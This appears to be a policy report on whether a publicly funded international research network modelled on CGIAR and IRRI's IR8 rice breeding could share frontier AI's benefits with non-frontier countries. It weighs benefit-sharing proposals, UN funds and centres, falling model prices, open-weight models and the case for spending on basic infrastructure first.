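# Can publicly funded international research networks spread the benefits of frontier AI safely?

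## How pooled crop research works and what sharing AI's benefits means

Since the 1960s, governments and foundations have jointly paid for international research centres that breed crops for poor countries and give the results away. Most of these centres now belong to a network called CGIAR. The question is whether a similar network could bring the benefits of advanced AI to countries that do not build it, and whether it could do so without also spreading the means to do harm.

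### The first centres

The model goes back to 1943, when the Mexican agriculture ministry and the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, set up a joint programme to train Mexican scientists, raise food production and steady the funding of the country's experiment stations. By 1960 the programme had trained more than 800 scientists, according to *CIMMYT's Early Years* (2024), a history of the maize and wheat centre that later grew out of it. By then the foundation had started similar programmes in Colombia, Chile and India, each working with a single country.

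In 1960 the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations, with help from the Philippine government, opened the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) at Los Baños in the Philippines to serve many countries.

Its backers had mixed motives. In *Two Blades of Grass*, an economic study of what followed, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) describe both a growing belief in rich countries that they owed help to the newly independent states of Asia and Africa, and a Cold War fear of peasant revolution. They think it was no coincidence that the United States supported rice research while it was sliding into a war in Indochina. These motives affected where the work went, and research concentrated on countries that seemed at risk of famine and political crisis, whatever their prospects for growth.

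### IR8, from cross to field

IRRI's first product was the rice variety IR8. It is the best-known modern variety, meaning one produced by scientific breeding, and its path from the first cross to the farm is well documented.

In 1960, rice farmers in the tropics mostly grew tall plants with long, weak stems. When fertilised, these plants tended to fall over (lodge), and the grain rotted in the water or was eaten by rats. Peter Jennings, IRRI's first rice breeder, tested how much lodging mattered by propping up tall plants with bamboo sticks. Chandler (1992), IRRI's first director, reports in his history of the institute, *An Adventure in Applied Science*, that the propped plants yielded about as much as varieties that stood unaided. They also responded well to nitrogen fertiliser, while unpropped plants did worse with it. So the breeders wanted a short plant with a stiff stem.

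To breed a new rice variety, IRRI needed parent plants. Jennings wrote 160 letters asking for seed, and about half brought samples. By the end of 1962 IRRI held 6,967 samples from 73 countries and territories, many of them from existing American, Japanese, Taiwanese and United Nations collections. Staff grew each sample in both the wet and dry seasons and recorded about 50 traits. They also sent seed to breeders elsewhere who asked for it, including 2,296 samples to 17 countries in 1963. By 1966 IRRI's collection was by far the largest single rice collection in the world.

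Late in 1962 Jennings and his assistants made 38 crosses, fertilising the flowers of one variety with the pollen of another. Eleven of the crosses used a short variety from Taiwan. The eighth cross combined Peta, a tall and vigorous Indonesian rice, with Dee-geo-woo-gen, a short Taiwanese one, and produced 130 seeds. Every plant grown from them was tall. The next generation, about 10,000 plants, had three tall plants for every short one, so the breeders concluded that a single recessive gene made the difference. A plant is short only if it inherits the short form of the gene from both parents, which happens in one case out of four. Chandler writes that IRRI could never have moved so fast if the inheritance had been complex.

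The breeders threw out the tall and late-ripening plants, sowed seed from the rest in a nursery infested with blast, a fungal disease, and discarded the plants that succumbed. Hank Beachell, who took over the material in 1963, chose 298 plants and planted the seed from each in its own row. The third plant in row 288 became IR8-288-3, later shortened to IR8.

Gollin and colleagues emphasise the scale of IRRI's breeding. They estimate that India's entire national rice programme made no more than a few dozen crosses a year around 1960, whereas IRRI averaged over 2,500 a year in its early years. IRRI started well below that average, since Chandler counts 38 crosses in 1962 and 270 in 1966. IR8 came from the 1962 crosses, which were about as many as India's programme made in a year. IRRI stood out in 1962 for its collection, which included the short Taiwanese parents, and for a staff with a clear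 idea of the plant they wanted. Luck also played a part, and Jennings, looking back in IRRI's magazine *Rice Today*, called it "just sheer luck". The large numbers probably mattered more later, when breeders had to combine short stems with disease resistance and better grain.

A line that thrives at Los Baños may fail in Thailand, so in 1965 breeders in the Philippines, Thailand, Malaysia, Hong Kong and Taiwan planted IR8-288-3 alongside other candidates. At Thailand's Bangkhen station it yielded 6,483 kilograms a hectare, nearly twice as much as the local variety. A year later stations from Mexico to Pakistan reported between 6 and 10 tonnes a hectare. These yields come from experimental plots. On one farm near IRRI, a 1967 crop of IR8 yielded a little over 5 tonnes a hectare, where traditional varieties had yielded under 3.

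The Mexican programme had run wheat trials of this kind since 1960, and *CIMMYT's Early Years* describes how they worked. The programme sent identical sets of experimental lines to partners around the world, who planted them under the same instructions, compared them with local varieties and returned the results. Scientists in Mexico analysed and published the results, so a small country that took part in one trial could learn from all of them.

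After the trials, the work passed to the national programmes, the public research services of individual countries. During late 1965 and 1966 IRRI sent them 6,000 packets of breeding lines across some 40 countries and territories. It put no restrictions on their use, so recipients could test, rename and release the lines. IR8 became Padi Ria in Malaysia, Magyaw in Burma and Peta Baru 8 in Indonesia. Many countries preferred other IRRI lines, or crossed them with local rice to suit their own soils, pests and tastes. Gollin and colleagues call this second round adaptive breeding, and note that even the most advanced developing countries still rely heavily on material from the international centres for it. Since 1975 IRRI has left the naming and release of varieties entirely to national programmes.

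IRRI gave seed away for free, but it sent its fullest set, 303 varieties and lines, only to countries where a Ford or Rockefeller Foundation representative lived, because it wanted to be sure the collection would be looked after.

Official release is the decision that a variety is fit for farmers to grow. In the Philippines, a national Seed Board makes this decision. IRRI also had its own seed committee, which argued at some length over IR8. The plant had an excellent build and very high yields, but its grain was chalky, broke in the mill and hardened as it cooled after cooking. It was also susceptible to bacterial blight and some strains of blast. *Breeding history* (Hargrove and Coffman, 2006) quotes Beachell on the committee's reasoning, "Enough rice was more important than grain quality." The committee named the variety on 14 November 1966. Breeders were already trying to correct its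 faults, using IR8 as a parent in more than 70 of that year's 270 crosses.

IRRI had been multiplying seed for months by then. In February 1966 it had 88 kilograms of pure IR8 seed. The farm superintendent planted single seedlings, widely spaced, over 13 hectares, fertilized them generously and harvested 71 tonnes, about 800 times the original amount, in one season. Philippine government agencies bought about 50 tonnes of it for selected farmers to multiply. In the 1966 wet season 43 of these farmers grew about 2,600 tonnes, and in the following dry season 35 of them grew nearly 5,000. IRRI also shipped 5.2 tonnes to eight other countries and small samples to 60 more.

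Any Philippine farmer who came to the institute and gave a name and address could get two kilograms of IR8 seed free, with a sheet of planting instructions. In the second half of 1966, 2,359 farmers came, from 48 of the country's 56 provinces. The instructions mattered because IR8 grew best only with fertiliser and good water control. Neighbours mattered even more, as later surveys found that most farmers who took up IR8 in 1967 had first seen it in someone else's field. Rice Today's *Changing the world with seeds* recounts that in India, a farmer named Nekkanti Subba Rao tried IR8 on his own land in 1967, then supervised its first large demonstration and seed multiplication, on about 2,000 hectares around his village.

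By 1970 modern varieties covered about half of the Philippines' rice land. The spread of such varieties through the developing world, along with fertiliser and irrigation, became known as the Green Revolution. Gollin and colleagues credit the varieties with raising food-crop yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010.

### From two centres to a network

The second centre came about partly because of a chance visit. Adolfo López Mateos, the president of Mexico, toured IRRI around 1960 and learned that its founders had modelled it on Mexico's Rockefeller programme, which was about to close. He urged the foundations to create an equivalent for maize and wheat in Mexico. A first attempt in 1963 failed to attract enough money. A second attempt in 1966 became the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center, known by its Spanish initials as CIMMYT. Two more centres followed in 1967, in Nigeria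 and Colombia, to work on other tropical crops.

Four institutes with international duties needed steadier funding than two foundations could give, so in 1971 governments, aid agencies and foundations formed the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, now called CGIAR. The World Bank, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Development Programme sponsored it. According to Lorek and Curry's *Past, Present, and Future Histories of CGIAR*, a committee of scientific experts at first chose which problems deserved the donors' money, and its usual solution was a new centre. The number of centres grew from four at the founding to thirteen by 1983 and eighteen a decade later.

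Mergers and closures have since reduced the number of centres to 15. In *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research*, Fowler and Coffey (2026) put the network's 2024 budget at about $1 billion, less than 1 percent of what the world spends on agricultural research. They report that donors earmark most of the network's budget for particular projects. Both men lead organisations that campaign for the centres. The centres still breed crops, and they also work on livestock, fish, water and farm policy. They keep 11 genebanks, which grew out of collections like the one Jennings began by post.

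### Frontier AI and two ways to use it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. Developers train these systems by using large numbers of specialised chips to process enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust the numbers inside the model, known as its parameters or weights. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing used for training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. The larger sum is about a fifth of CGIAR's yearly budget.

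Few countries have companies that can build frontier AI. As of late 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best models that anyone can download, which are some months behind. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues named the United States and China as the main frontier states and mentioned companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as possible entrants. Nearly everyone else lives in a non-frontier state, where no company or public body builds such systems.

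People in those states can still use them. With hosted access, the model stays on its provider's computers. A person types into an app, or a local firm's software sends requests through an interface called an API. The user needs an internet connection and often a paid account, but no special hardware. The provider can monitor, limit or end this use. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela.

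An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters. Anyone with suitable computers can download it, run it without asking permission and alter it, for instance by training it further on a local language. India's government has made applications built on freely available models a core part of its national AI programme. The user pays for the computing, and the developer cannot take the model back once others have copied it, even if it turns out to be dangerous.

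IR8 seed was the closer of the two to the open-weight model. A farmer with two kilograms could sow it, save part of the harvest as seed and give some to a neighbour, and a breeder could cross it with any variety they chose. The comparison is imperfect because a copied model needs chips and electricity to run, while seed multiplies in an ordinary field.

### Three things a network could share

Benefit-sharing is the usual name for deliberate efforts to give other countries access to AI's economic or social benefits, beyond what markets deliver. Two of the motives that Dennis and colleagues list, growth in poor countries and goodwill toward rich ones, would have been familiar to IRRI's founders. The paper also lists technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and values. It sorts the proposals by what would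 be shared.

A programme can share the resources used to build AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Under one proposal, several states would jointly fund a pool of computing power, much as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN. Researchers in poorer countries would be among those entitled to use it. But each resource depends on the others, so computing time is of little use to a country without engineers or training data.

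It can also share access to finished systems, by making hosted models cheaper or supporting open-weight ones. The Export-Import Bank of the United States already does a little of this by lending to poorer countries that buy American AI. Between January 2020 and September 2023 it authorised nearly $8 million for this, a small fraction of the cost of training a single leading model.

Or it can share money. Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever passed a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Recipients could spend the money on AI or anything else. The company would have to promise this before it earned such profits, since it would have much less reason to do so afterwards.

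Crop research falls under more than one of these headings. Farmers planted IR8 seed as a finished product, breeders used it as raw material for new crosses, and the donors' money went mainly to the centres that produced it. An AI network built the same way would probably also mix forms, for example by adapting open-weight models for public use and training local staff to adapt them further.

People hold roughly four views on whether to build a publicly funded international network for AI research. Supporters argue that markets will neglect the needs of poor countries, as they once neglected tropical food crops, so governments should pay for shared AI research and give away the results. Sceptics of public provision answer that falling prices and open-weight models are already spreading AI around the world, so public money would do more good if spent on power lines, internet connections and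 affordable devices. Critics of donor-led development object that whoever pays for such a network will set its priorities and can withdraw its services, leaving recipients more dependent than before. Those who put security first would withhold or closely control the most capable systems, because a model that helps a hospital or laboratory may also help someone build a weapon.

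## The case for a publicly funded AI research network

Supporters of a network first argue that markets favor rich countries, because companies build what customers will pay for and customers in rich countries can pay the most. When the United Nations' scientific panel on AI released its first report in July 2026, its co-chair, the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, warned that the forces pushing AI ahead are not the ones that will spread its benefits (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

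*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how commercial AI developers might neglect some users. A model may work badly in a country's languages or reflect values that few people there share. Its developer may charge more than poorer users can afford. The developer may also fear that outsiders would copy the model, and so refuse them the deep access they would need to adapt it for a clinic or a school. As evidence of the language problem, the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the UN panel found large gaps in performance in many under-represented languages.

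### Why pool public money

Knowledge costs a lot to produce and little to copy, which gives governments a reason to pay for it together. For example, people speak Hausa in Nigeria, Niger, Ghana, Cameroon and Chad, among other countries. Suppose a good set of recorded and transcribed Hausa speech would cost $10 million to make and be worth $3 million to each of those five countries. No government would spend $10 million alone to get back $3 million, but together the five would get back $15 million. They may still fail to act, because each would prefer to let the others pay and then use the result.

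A company could make the data set and sell it, but only if its customers could together cover the $10 million. Anyone who could not afford it would go without, even though an extra copy costs almost nothing. A jointly funded institute can pay for the data set once and give it away, as IRRI did with its breeding lines.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole models. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. A network could therefore give a model away, but someone would have to keep paying for the computers that run it.

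Few poor countries could bear even the smaller costs alone. The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers of AI capacity. Those in the bottom tier have unreliable electricity and internet, very few specialists and hardly any organised data. Returns on investment there are often too low to attract private money. In 2024, 84 percent of the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states, had no national AI strategy.

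Some supporters of pooled public money add a moral case to the economic one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, hold that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They contrast two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, kept obstetric forceps secret for about a century, during which women and babies died whom the forceps might have saved. Volvo, whose engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, let other carmakers use the design without paying royalties.

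Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base their claim on several grounds, including human rights, the luck of where a person is born, and the worldwide stock of knowledge that every inventor draws on. They concede that in most situations people do not yet need AI to secure their basic rights, so the argument from human rights has limited force for now. They also leave the choice of institutions open, mentioning free commercial services and open models alongside coordinated public action, so a reader could accept their whole argument and still oppose a publicly funded network.

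### Acemoglu's "Green Revolution for AI"

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the comparison with crops explicitly in a 2020 column for Project Syndicate, writing, "We now need a Green Revolution for AI."

Acemoglu built on an idea from the 1970s and 1980s that economists called "inappropriate technology". Because labour is expensive in rich countries, engineers there design machines that save it. The same machines may be of little use in a country with many workers and little capital. Acemoglu saw a similar problem with seeds, since research in temperate countries does not necessarily produce varieties that suit the tropics. He thought AI was developing the same problem. A few American and Chinese companies paid for most of the research and aimed much of it at automating routine work, although cheap labour was still the main advantage of most poor countries. He argued that those countries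 would gain more from AI that improved teaching and health care or gave farmers and small manufacturers useful information.

He wanted governments and researchers in rich countries to steer AI toward helping workers instead of replacing them. He also wanted developing countries to set their own goals for AI and start building toward them, with coordination and money from organisations such as the UN. He called this a tall order, partly because demagogues and autocrats led so many of the countries concerned.

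The breeders of IR8, Jennings and Beachell, were both Americans. Acemoglu wrongly credited it to two Indian scientists at IRRI, Surajit De Datta and Gurdev Khush, working with Western researchers, and wrote that most of the intellectual leadership of the Green Revolution came from developing countries. Those countries did much of the later adaptation, which was essential, but they did not lead IRRI in its early years. This matters because Acemoglu wanted developing countries to lead the effort on AI, and IR8 is weak evidence that they had led such an effort before.

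His description of AI is more dated than his economics. He described systems that recognised patterns and images, made predictions and processed language. Companies mostly used them to automate particular tasks, so it made sense to ask which tasks they chose. Today's leading models are general. The same model can draft advertisements, explain fractions and summarise a patient's history, so a poor country does not have to wait for someone to invent an AI for teaching. But the country may still lack a version that works in its own languages and has been tested in its schools.

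Acemoglu also did not discuss open-weight models, which small countries can now build on. His worry about jobs has held up better, and may apply more widely now that AI can do some of the office work that countries such as India and the Philippines sell abroad.

### Four designs

Since 2023 several groups have proposed designs for such an effort. Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, outlined a Frontier AI Collaborative that would help poorer countries access advanced systems. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more general scheme for sharing AI's gains safely. Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized powers train a frontier model together, in a plan published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI and a network of centres that would train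 people and exchange knowledge. Guterres worked out the fund's design a year later.

| Proposal | Who would pay | What it would share | With whom | On what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Member states and development programmes, working with AI companies | Access to advanced models, training and infrastructure | Member states and people whom commercial AI serves badly | Possibly joining a safety agreement; no access for states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends |
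| Benefit-sharing framework (Adan and colleagues) | Redistribution of AI's economic gains | Money, technology and skills | Mainly countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America | Controls on the spread of dangerous capabilities |
| Mid-sized powers' partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Members, in money, computing power, data or staff | A jointly trained frontier model and research findings | Members, perhaps in proportion to what they put in | Licence terms and national security limits |
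| Global Fund for AI (United Nations) | Governments and foundations, voluntarily, with possible help from companies and development banks | Grants for skills, computing, data, models and national strategies | Countries with the least AI capacity | Possibly, progress toward agreed targets |

The Collaborative could buy access from existing developers or pay them to build what is missing. It is partly based on Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts for poor countries, sometimes by promising in advance to buy a vaccine. An AI version might pay a company to improve its model's Hausa and then offer the model cheaply across West Africa.

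Ho and colleagues also suggest a more ambitious use for the Collaborative, in which states could gain access to its technology by accepting stricter rules on AI, such as limits on military uses. The precedent they cite for holding a powerful technology in common is the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank, a reserve of uranium for states whose normal supply of reactor fuel fails. Setting such conditions can conflict with spreading the benefits of AI. If a government refused the rules, its schools and clinics would lose those benefits too, though they had no part in the decision.

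They acknowledge the proposal's weaknesses. They think poor countries face much more fundamental obstacles than lack of access, and they are unsure whether a Collaborative would do more good than other kinds of aid. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, similarly says on a United Nations page about the panel's first report that AI's benefits arrive where institutions, skills and data already exist. A network that ignored this would mostly help its better-off recipients.

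Adan and colleagues treat sharing and restraint as parts of the same bargain. Their framework combines redistributing profits and transferring technology with measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities, and it covers what recipient countries need before they can benefit. The bargain is easiest to keep when the shared technology is harmless, such as a crop-disease classifier, and hardest when it is a general-purpose model.

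The Global Fund for AI is closest to ordinary development aid. Guterres proposed starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, enough to help a group of countries out of the bottom tier within two to four years. Countries in the next tier have basic computing facilities at universities or government institutions, a small but growing number of specialists, and some pilot projects in areas such as health or farming. If the UN divided the money equally among the 92 states it classes as vulnerable, each would receive roughly $11 million to $33 million.

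A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipient representatives would guide the fund, and independent experts would assess proposals. Guterres suggests that the fund pay out as countries meet agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does.

He also suggests raising the money from large technology platforms, which could volunteer between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $10 trillion in transactions at the lower rate and $2 trillion at the higher rate.

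Another idea is to copy the bonds that help finance Gavi. Donor governments sign binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank arranges bonds against those pledges, and Gavi gets the cash at once. Guterres thinks this would suit data centres, which need a lot of money up front. The buildings may last as long as the pledges, but the chips inside them go out of date within a few years, so donors could still be paying in the 2040s for machines that nobody uses.

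### Adapting models or training a new one

The phrase "AI research network" can mean two very different projects. One would make existing models work for more people, and the other would train a new model to compete with those of the leading companies.

The UN's scientific panel leans toward having most countries adapt existing models. In a November 2026 brief, it concluded that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that a country can adapt an open language model at modest cost, using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. The panel considers data and the rules for managing it the most reusable things to invest in, but finds that they receive the least investment. This closely fits the economic argument for a network, since a data set like the Hausa one costs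 the same to make whether one country uses it or five.

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and project that one will cost $6.6 billion by 2028. Over the same period, they project that the cost of a leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion to nearly $21 billion. These figures cover one run and one cluster, and a frontier laboratory may pay for several in a year. The projections assume that past growth rates will continue, and Abecassis and colleagues advise treating them with caution. If the 2028 figure is about right, one run would cost more than six times what CGIAR spends in a year.

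Abecassis and colleagues think mid-sized powers should pay anyway. They put America's share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. They argue that countries that rely on American or Chinese systems may lose access or face worse terms, and that countries that avoid those systems may fall behind economically and militarily. They are also sceptical of open models, because some licences restrict military or commercial uses and because security agencies will probably press developers to stop releasing open models once they become dangerous enough.

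They argue that the talent is available because 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But the 87 include people from those other countries who work at American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to come home. The partnership would also depend on American chips, at least at first.

The argument that markets neglect some needs gives little support to such a partnership. Companies already spend enormous sums on general capability because rich customers want it, but they have less reason to collect Hausa speech or test a model in rural clinics. The case for joint frontier training rests on independence and security, and the main beneficiaries would be countries that already have strong researchers, data and computing power. Abecassis and colleagues, who cite CERN and Airbus among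 their precedents, assume for illustration that members would license the model, though members could choose to release it openly. Most of the countries that Guterres's fund is meant to help could not afford a founding member's share.

The two projects also carry different risks. An adaptation network would mostly work with models that anyone can download, so it would add fairly little to what a malicious person could already do, although careless retraining can weaken a model's safeguards. A frontier consortium would create a new and possibly dangerous model, then have to protect it from theft while several governments used it. It could also spend billions and still end up behind the leading companies. Proponents reply that the consortium would still leave its members with trained staff, data and computing facilities.

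Adaptation has its own weakness because it depends on developers continuing to publish good models. Abecassis and colleagues warned that releases might stop. A year later, Chinese developers were still publishing strong models, but a network would need a plan in case they stop.

### What exists by late 2026

So far the UN has mainly set up forums to assess evidence and hold discussions. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries. The panel reviews existing research and does not run laboratories.

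The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) describes a meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups, with an agenda that included AI's opportunities, its risks and the divide between countries. Guterres named capacity as one of his four priorities there, along with safety, human rights and transparency.

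Governments are interested in AI. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, but only five delegations raised it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States, however, is wary of giving the UN a larger role. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that month that talks on AI must not drift toward global governance. A fund that adapts models for schools would not need governing powers, but it would be harder to finance without American money.

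The Global Fund for AI remains a proposal. In February 2026 Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion (UN Geneva, 2026), but donors had not pledged that sum. In July he was still preparing recommendations for the fund, according to the Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so the fund will soon need another advocate.

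The UN does have a small fund for digital projects, the Digital Cooperation Fund, which supports the panel and the Dialogue. The fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) reports total commitments of $8.6 million as of March 2026, less than a third of one percent of Guterres's target. That total covers public digital services and open-source software as well as AI, and the fund may have spent less than donors have committed.

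Other announcements involve much larger sums. At a summit in early 2025, African leaders resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund for the continent. A few months later, Guterres warned that several AI funds announced around the world had no clear source of money. Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI, also began with pledges. The French government, foundations and technology companies launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to support open data and tools. Like CGIAR, it has both public and philanthropic backers.

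The UN's network of AI centres has made more visible progress than its fund. In early 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Rwanda, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. By July, more than 20 had. Each government nominated its own national institutions, so the network has the equivalent of crop research's national programmes but no equivalent of IRRI. In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres also raised the possibility of shared regional centres. Those would come closer to the crop model if several governments jointly funded them and let them work on problems that no single member would fund.

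## The case for markets, open models and basic infrastructure instead

Sceptics of a publicly funded AI network start their argument from the fact that software spreads faster than seed. IRRI needed a whole season to multiply its first stock of IR8 rice seed, but a company can open a hosted model to another country within days, and anyone with a good connection can copy an open-weight model in hours.

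### How far AI spreads without help

By January 2025 people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's Llama 3.1, according to Dennis and colleagues. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), a study of what AI means for developing countries, compares this with the spread of older technologies. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity about 40 and the internet about 20. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, middle-income countries accounted for half its traffic. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) attributes this rapid uptake partly to the devices and digital services that people already had.

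The comparison is too favourable to AI. Trying a free website takes a minute, while a factory owner who bought a steam engine had to reorganise the work around it. Middle-income countries also hold well over half of the world's people, and in April 2025 fewer than 1 percent of internet users in low-income countries had taken up ChatGPT. Seed sometimes spread quickly too, as the rice variety IR8 and its successors did in the Philippines.

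Still, companies have a sound commercial reason to serve poorer customers. They have already paid to train their models, so an extra user costs them only the computing needed to answer that user's questions. Some also own several stages of production, from chips to apps, which can lower the price because no separate firm adds a margin at each stage. The World Bank warns that these companies could later use this position to shut out rivals or lock in customers.

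### What has happened to prices

Providers usually charge software developers by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. In late 2022, a million tokens from a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, cost about $20. By late 2024 the price was $0.07, the World Bank reports. On average, the price fell by a factor of about 17 each year.

The research group Epoch AI did a similar exercise with six benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. It tracked how the price of using a model that could reach a given score on each test changed over the three years to March 2025. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI is unsure whether they will last.

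Prices per token can mislead, because some newer models use many more tokens to reach an answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of the cost per correct answer. This cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only about 3-fold on the harder AIME 2024 competition.

Prices have fallen steadily for cheaper models but not for the best ones. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, combined prices for 318 models on the marketplace OpenRouter with other records from 2020 to 2026. Prices of economy models halved every 1.1 years and those of mid-range models every 1.55 years. Flagship prices showed almost no steady trend, largely because models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that do not.

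Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* offers a way to reconcile these findings. A new ability is expensive at first because the model does a lot of computing for each answer, but the price of that ability then drops quickly. So a ministry that needs a fixed level of quality, say for answering questions from a treatment manual, can expect large savings if it waits a year or two, while one that always wants the best model should not expect its bill to fall much.

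### How close open-weight models come

Countries that do not want to rely on one seller can use open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. How far these trail the leading closed models depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows the top score on its combined index of many benchmarks rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, an open model seven points below the leader is about six months behind.

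A six-month lag matters little to a clinic that wants help with a treatment manual, but it matters more in fraud detection and cyberdefence. The World Bank notes that defenders in these fields have to keep up with attackers who may be using the newest systems.

Companies have so far released many open models. Between 2018 and 2024, at least 94 companies developed more than 250 foundation models, the general models on which others build applications, and released more than half under some form of open licence. Developers have built on these to make models for their own regions, such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. The number of AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is a looser sign of uptake. It doubled in three years to more than 206,000 in 2025, and India has more AI activity on the site than any rich country except the United States. Open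 models also help people who never download one, because sellers of closed models have to compete with them on price.

The continued supply of open models depends on company strategy. A firm tends to give technology away when it gains more in neighbouring markets than it loses in the market it opens up. Meta once released strong open models, but it has paused work on its most powerful one and launched its newer Muse Spark as a closed product. The open share of models that Stanford's AI Index counts as notable fell from 56 percent in 2020 to 40 percent in 2025.

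The World Bank's description of this as a steady decline and a closing window is stronger than its figures support. The share was still 50 percent in 2023, dropped to 39 percent in 2024 and then barely moved. The share also measures how many developers publish their models, but a poor country mostly needs two or three good ones to choose from. The risk is still real, because a published model goes out of date even though a country can keep it forever.

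### Spending on foundations first

Sceptics also argue that if good models are cheap or free, something else must be holding poor countries back. In 2024, 32 percent of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68 percent had no consistent internet access. Among the region's ten-year-olds, 89 percent could not read and understand a simple text. A better model would do little for a child in a school without reliable electricity or internet access.

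In a report published in August 2026, the World Bank advises countries to adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local conditions and only later try to advance the frontier. It expects adaptation to bring the largest gains and considers frontier models unrealistic for most developing countries soon. Five American companies were expected to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about 750 times CGIAR's yearly budget. In the report's press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the Bank urges governments to close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions first.

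The Center for Global Development, a research institute that studies how to reduce poverty, reaches a similar conclusion from public finances in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (November 2026). It points out that many developing countries already carry heavy public debt, which leaves little room for AI industrial policy, meaning state support for a home-grown AI industry. It adds that governments often measure the full cost of such policy poorly. It recommends that developing countries improve governance and make it easier for businesses to put existing AI to productive use.

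Tax breaks are one way such costs can build up. One government has granted foreign cloud and data-centre companies a tax holiday until 2047. The World Bank fears that countries will undercut one another with similar offers, leaving the public with much of the risk while the companies keep much of the profit.

Cheap electricity may not make these plans viable either. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modelled trade in AI computing across 85 countries. Chips make up most of the cost and sell at world prices, so the cost of producing computing power differs by only 12 to 20 percent between countries. Buyers' doubts about a country's regulation, data protection or power contracts can easily cancel an advantage that small.

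National self-sufficiency looks even worse. The World Bank argues in *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of its 2026 report, that a country with its own data centre still needs foreign chips and software, and that costs rise for everyone when each country builds separately. It recommends using several suppliers, choosing open models and bargaining jointly with other countries. Joshi (2026) draws on India and the United Arab Emirates in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* and also finds complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for most nations, though she thinks they can avoid depending on the United States or China.

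These are strong arguments against a consortium of poor countries training its own frontier model, but much weaker ones against a network that adapts existing models. The World Bank itself wants shared data in local languages and better evidence about which AI projects work. It found that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measured the effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Public money could usefully fund such research, because a company has little reason to pay for a trial that might show its product is useless.

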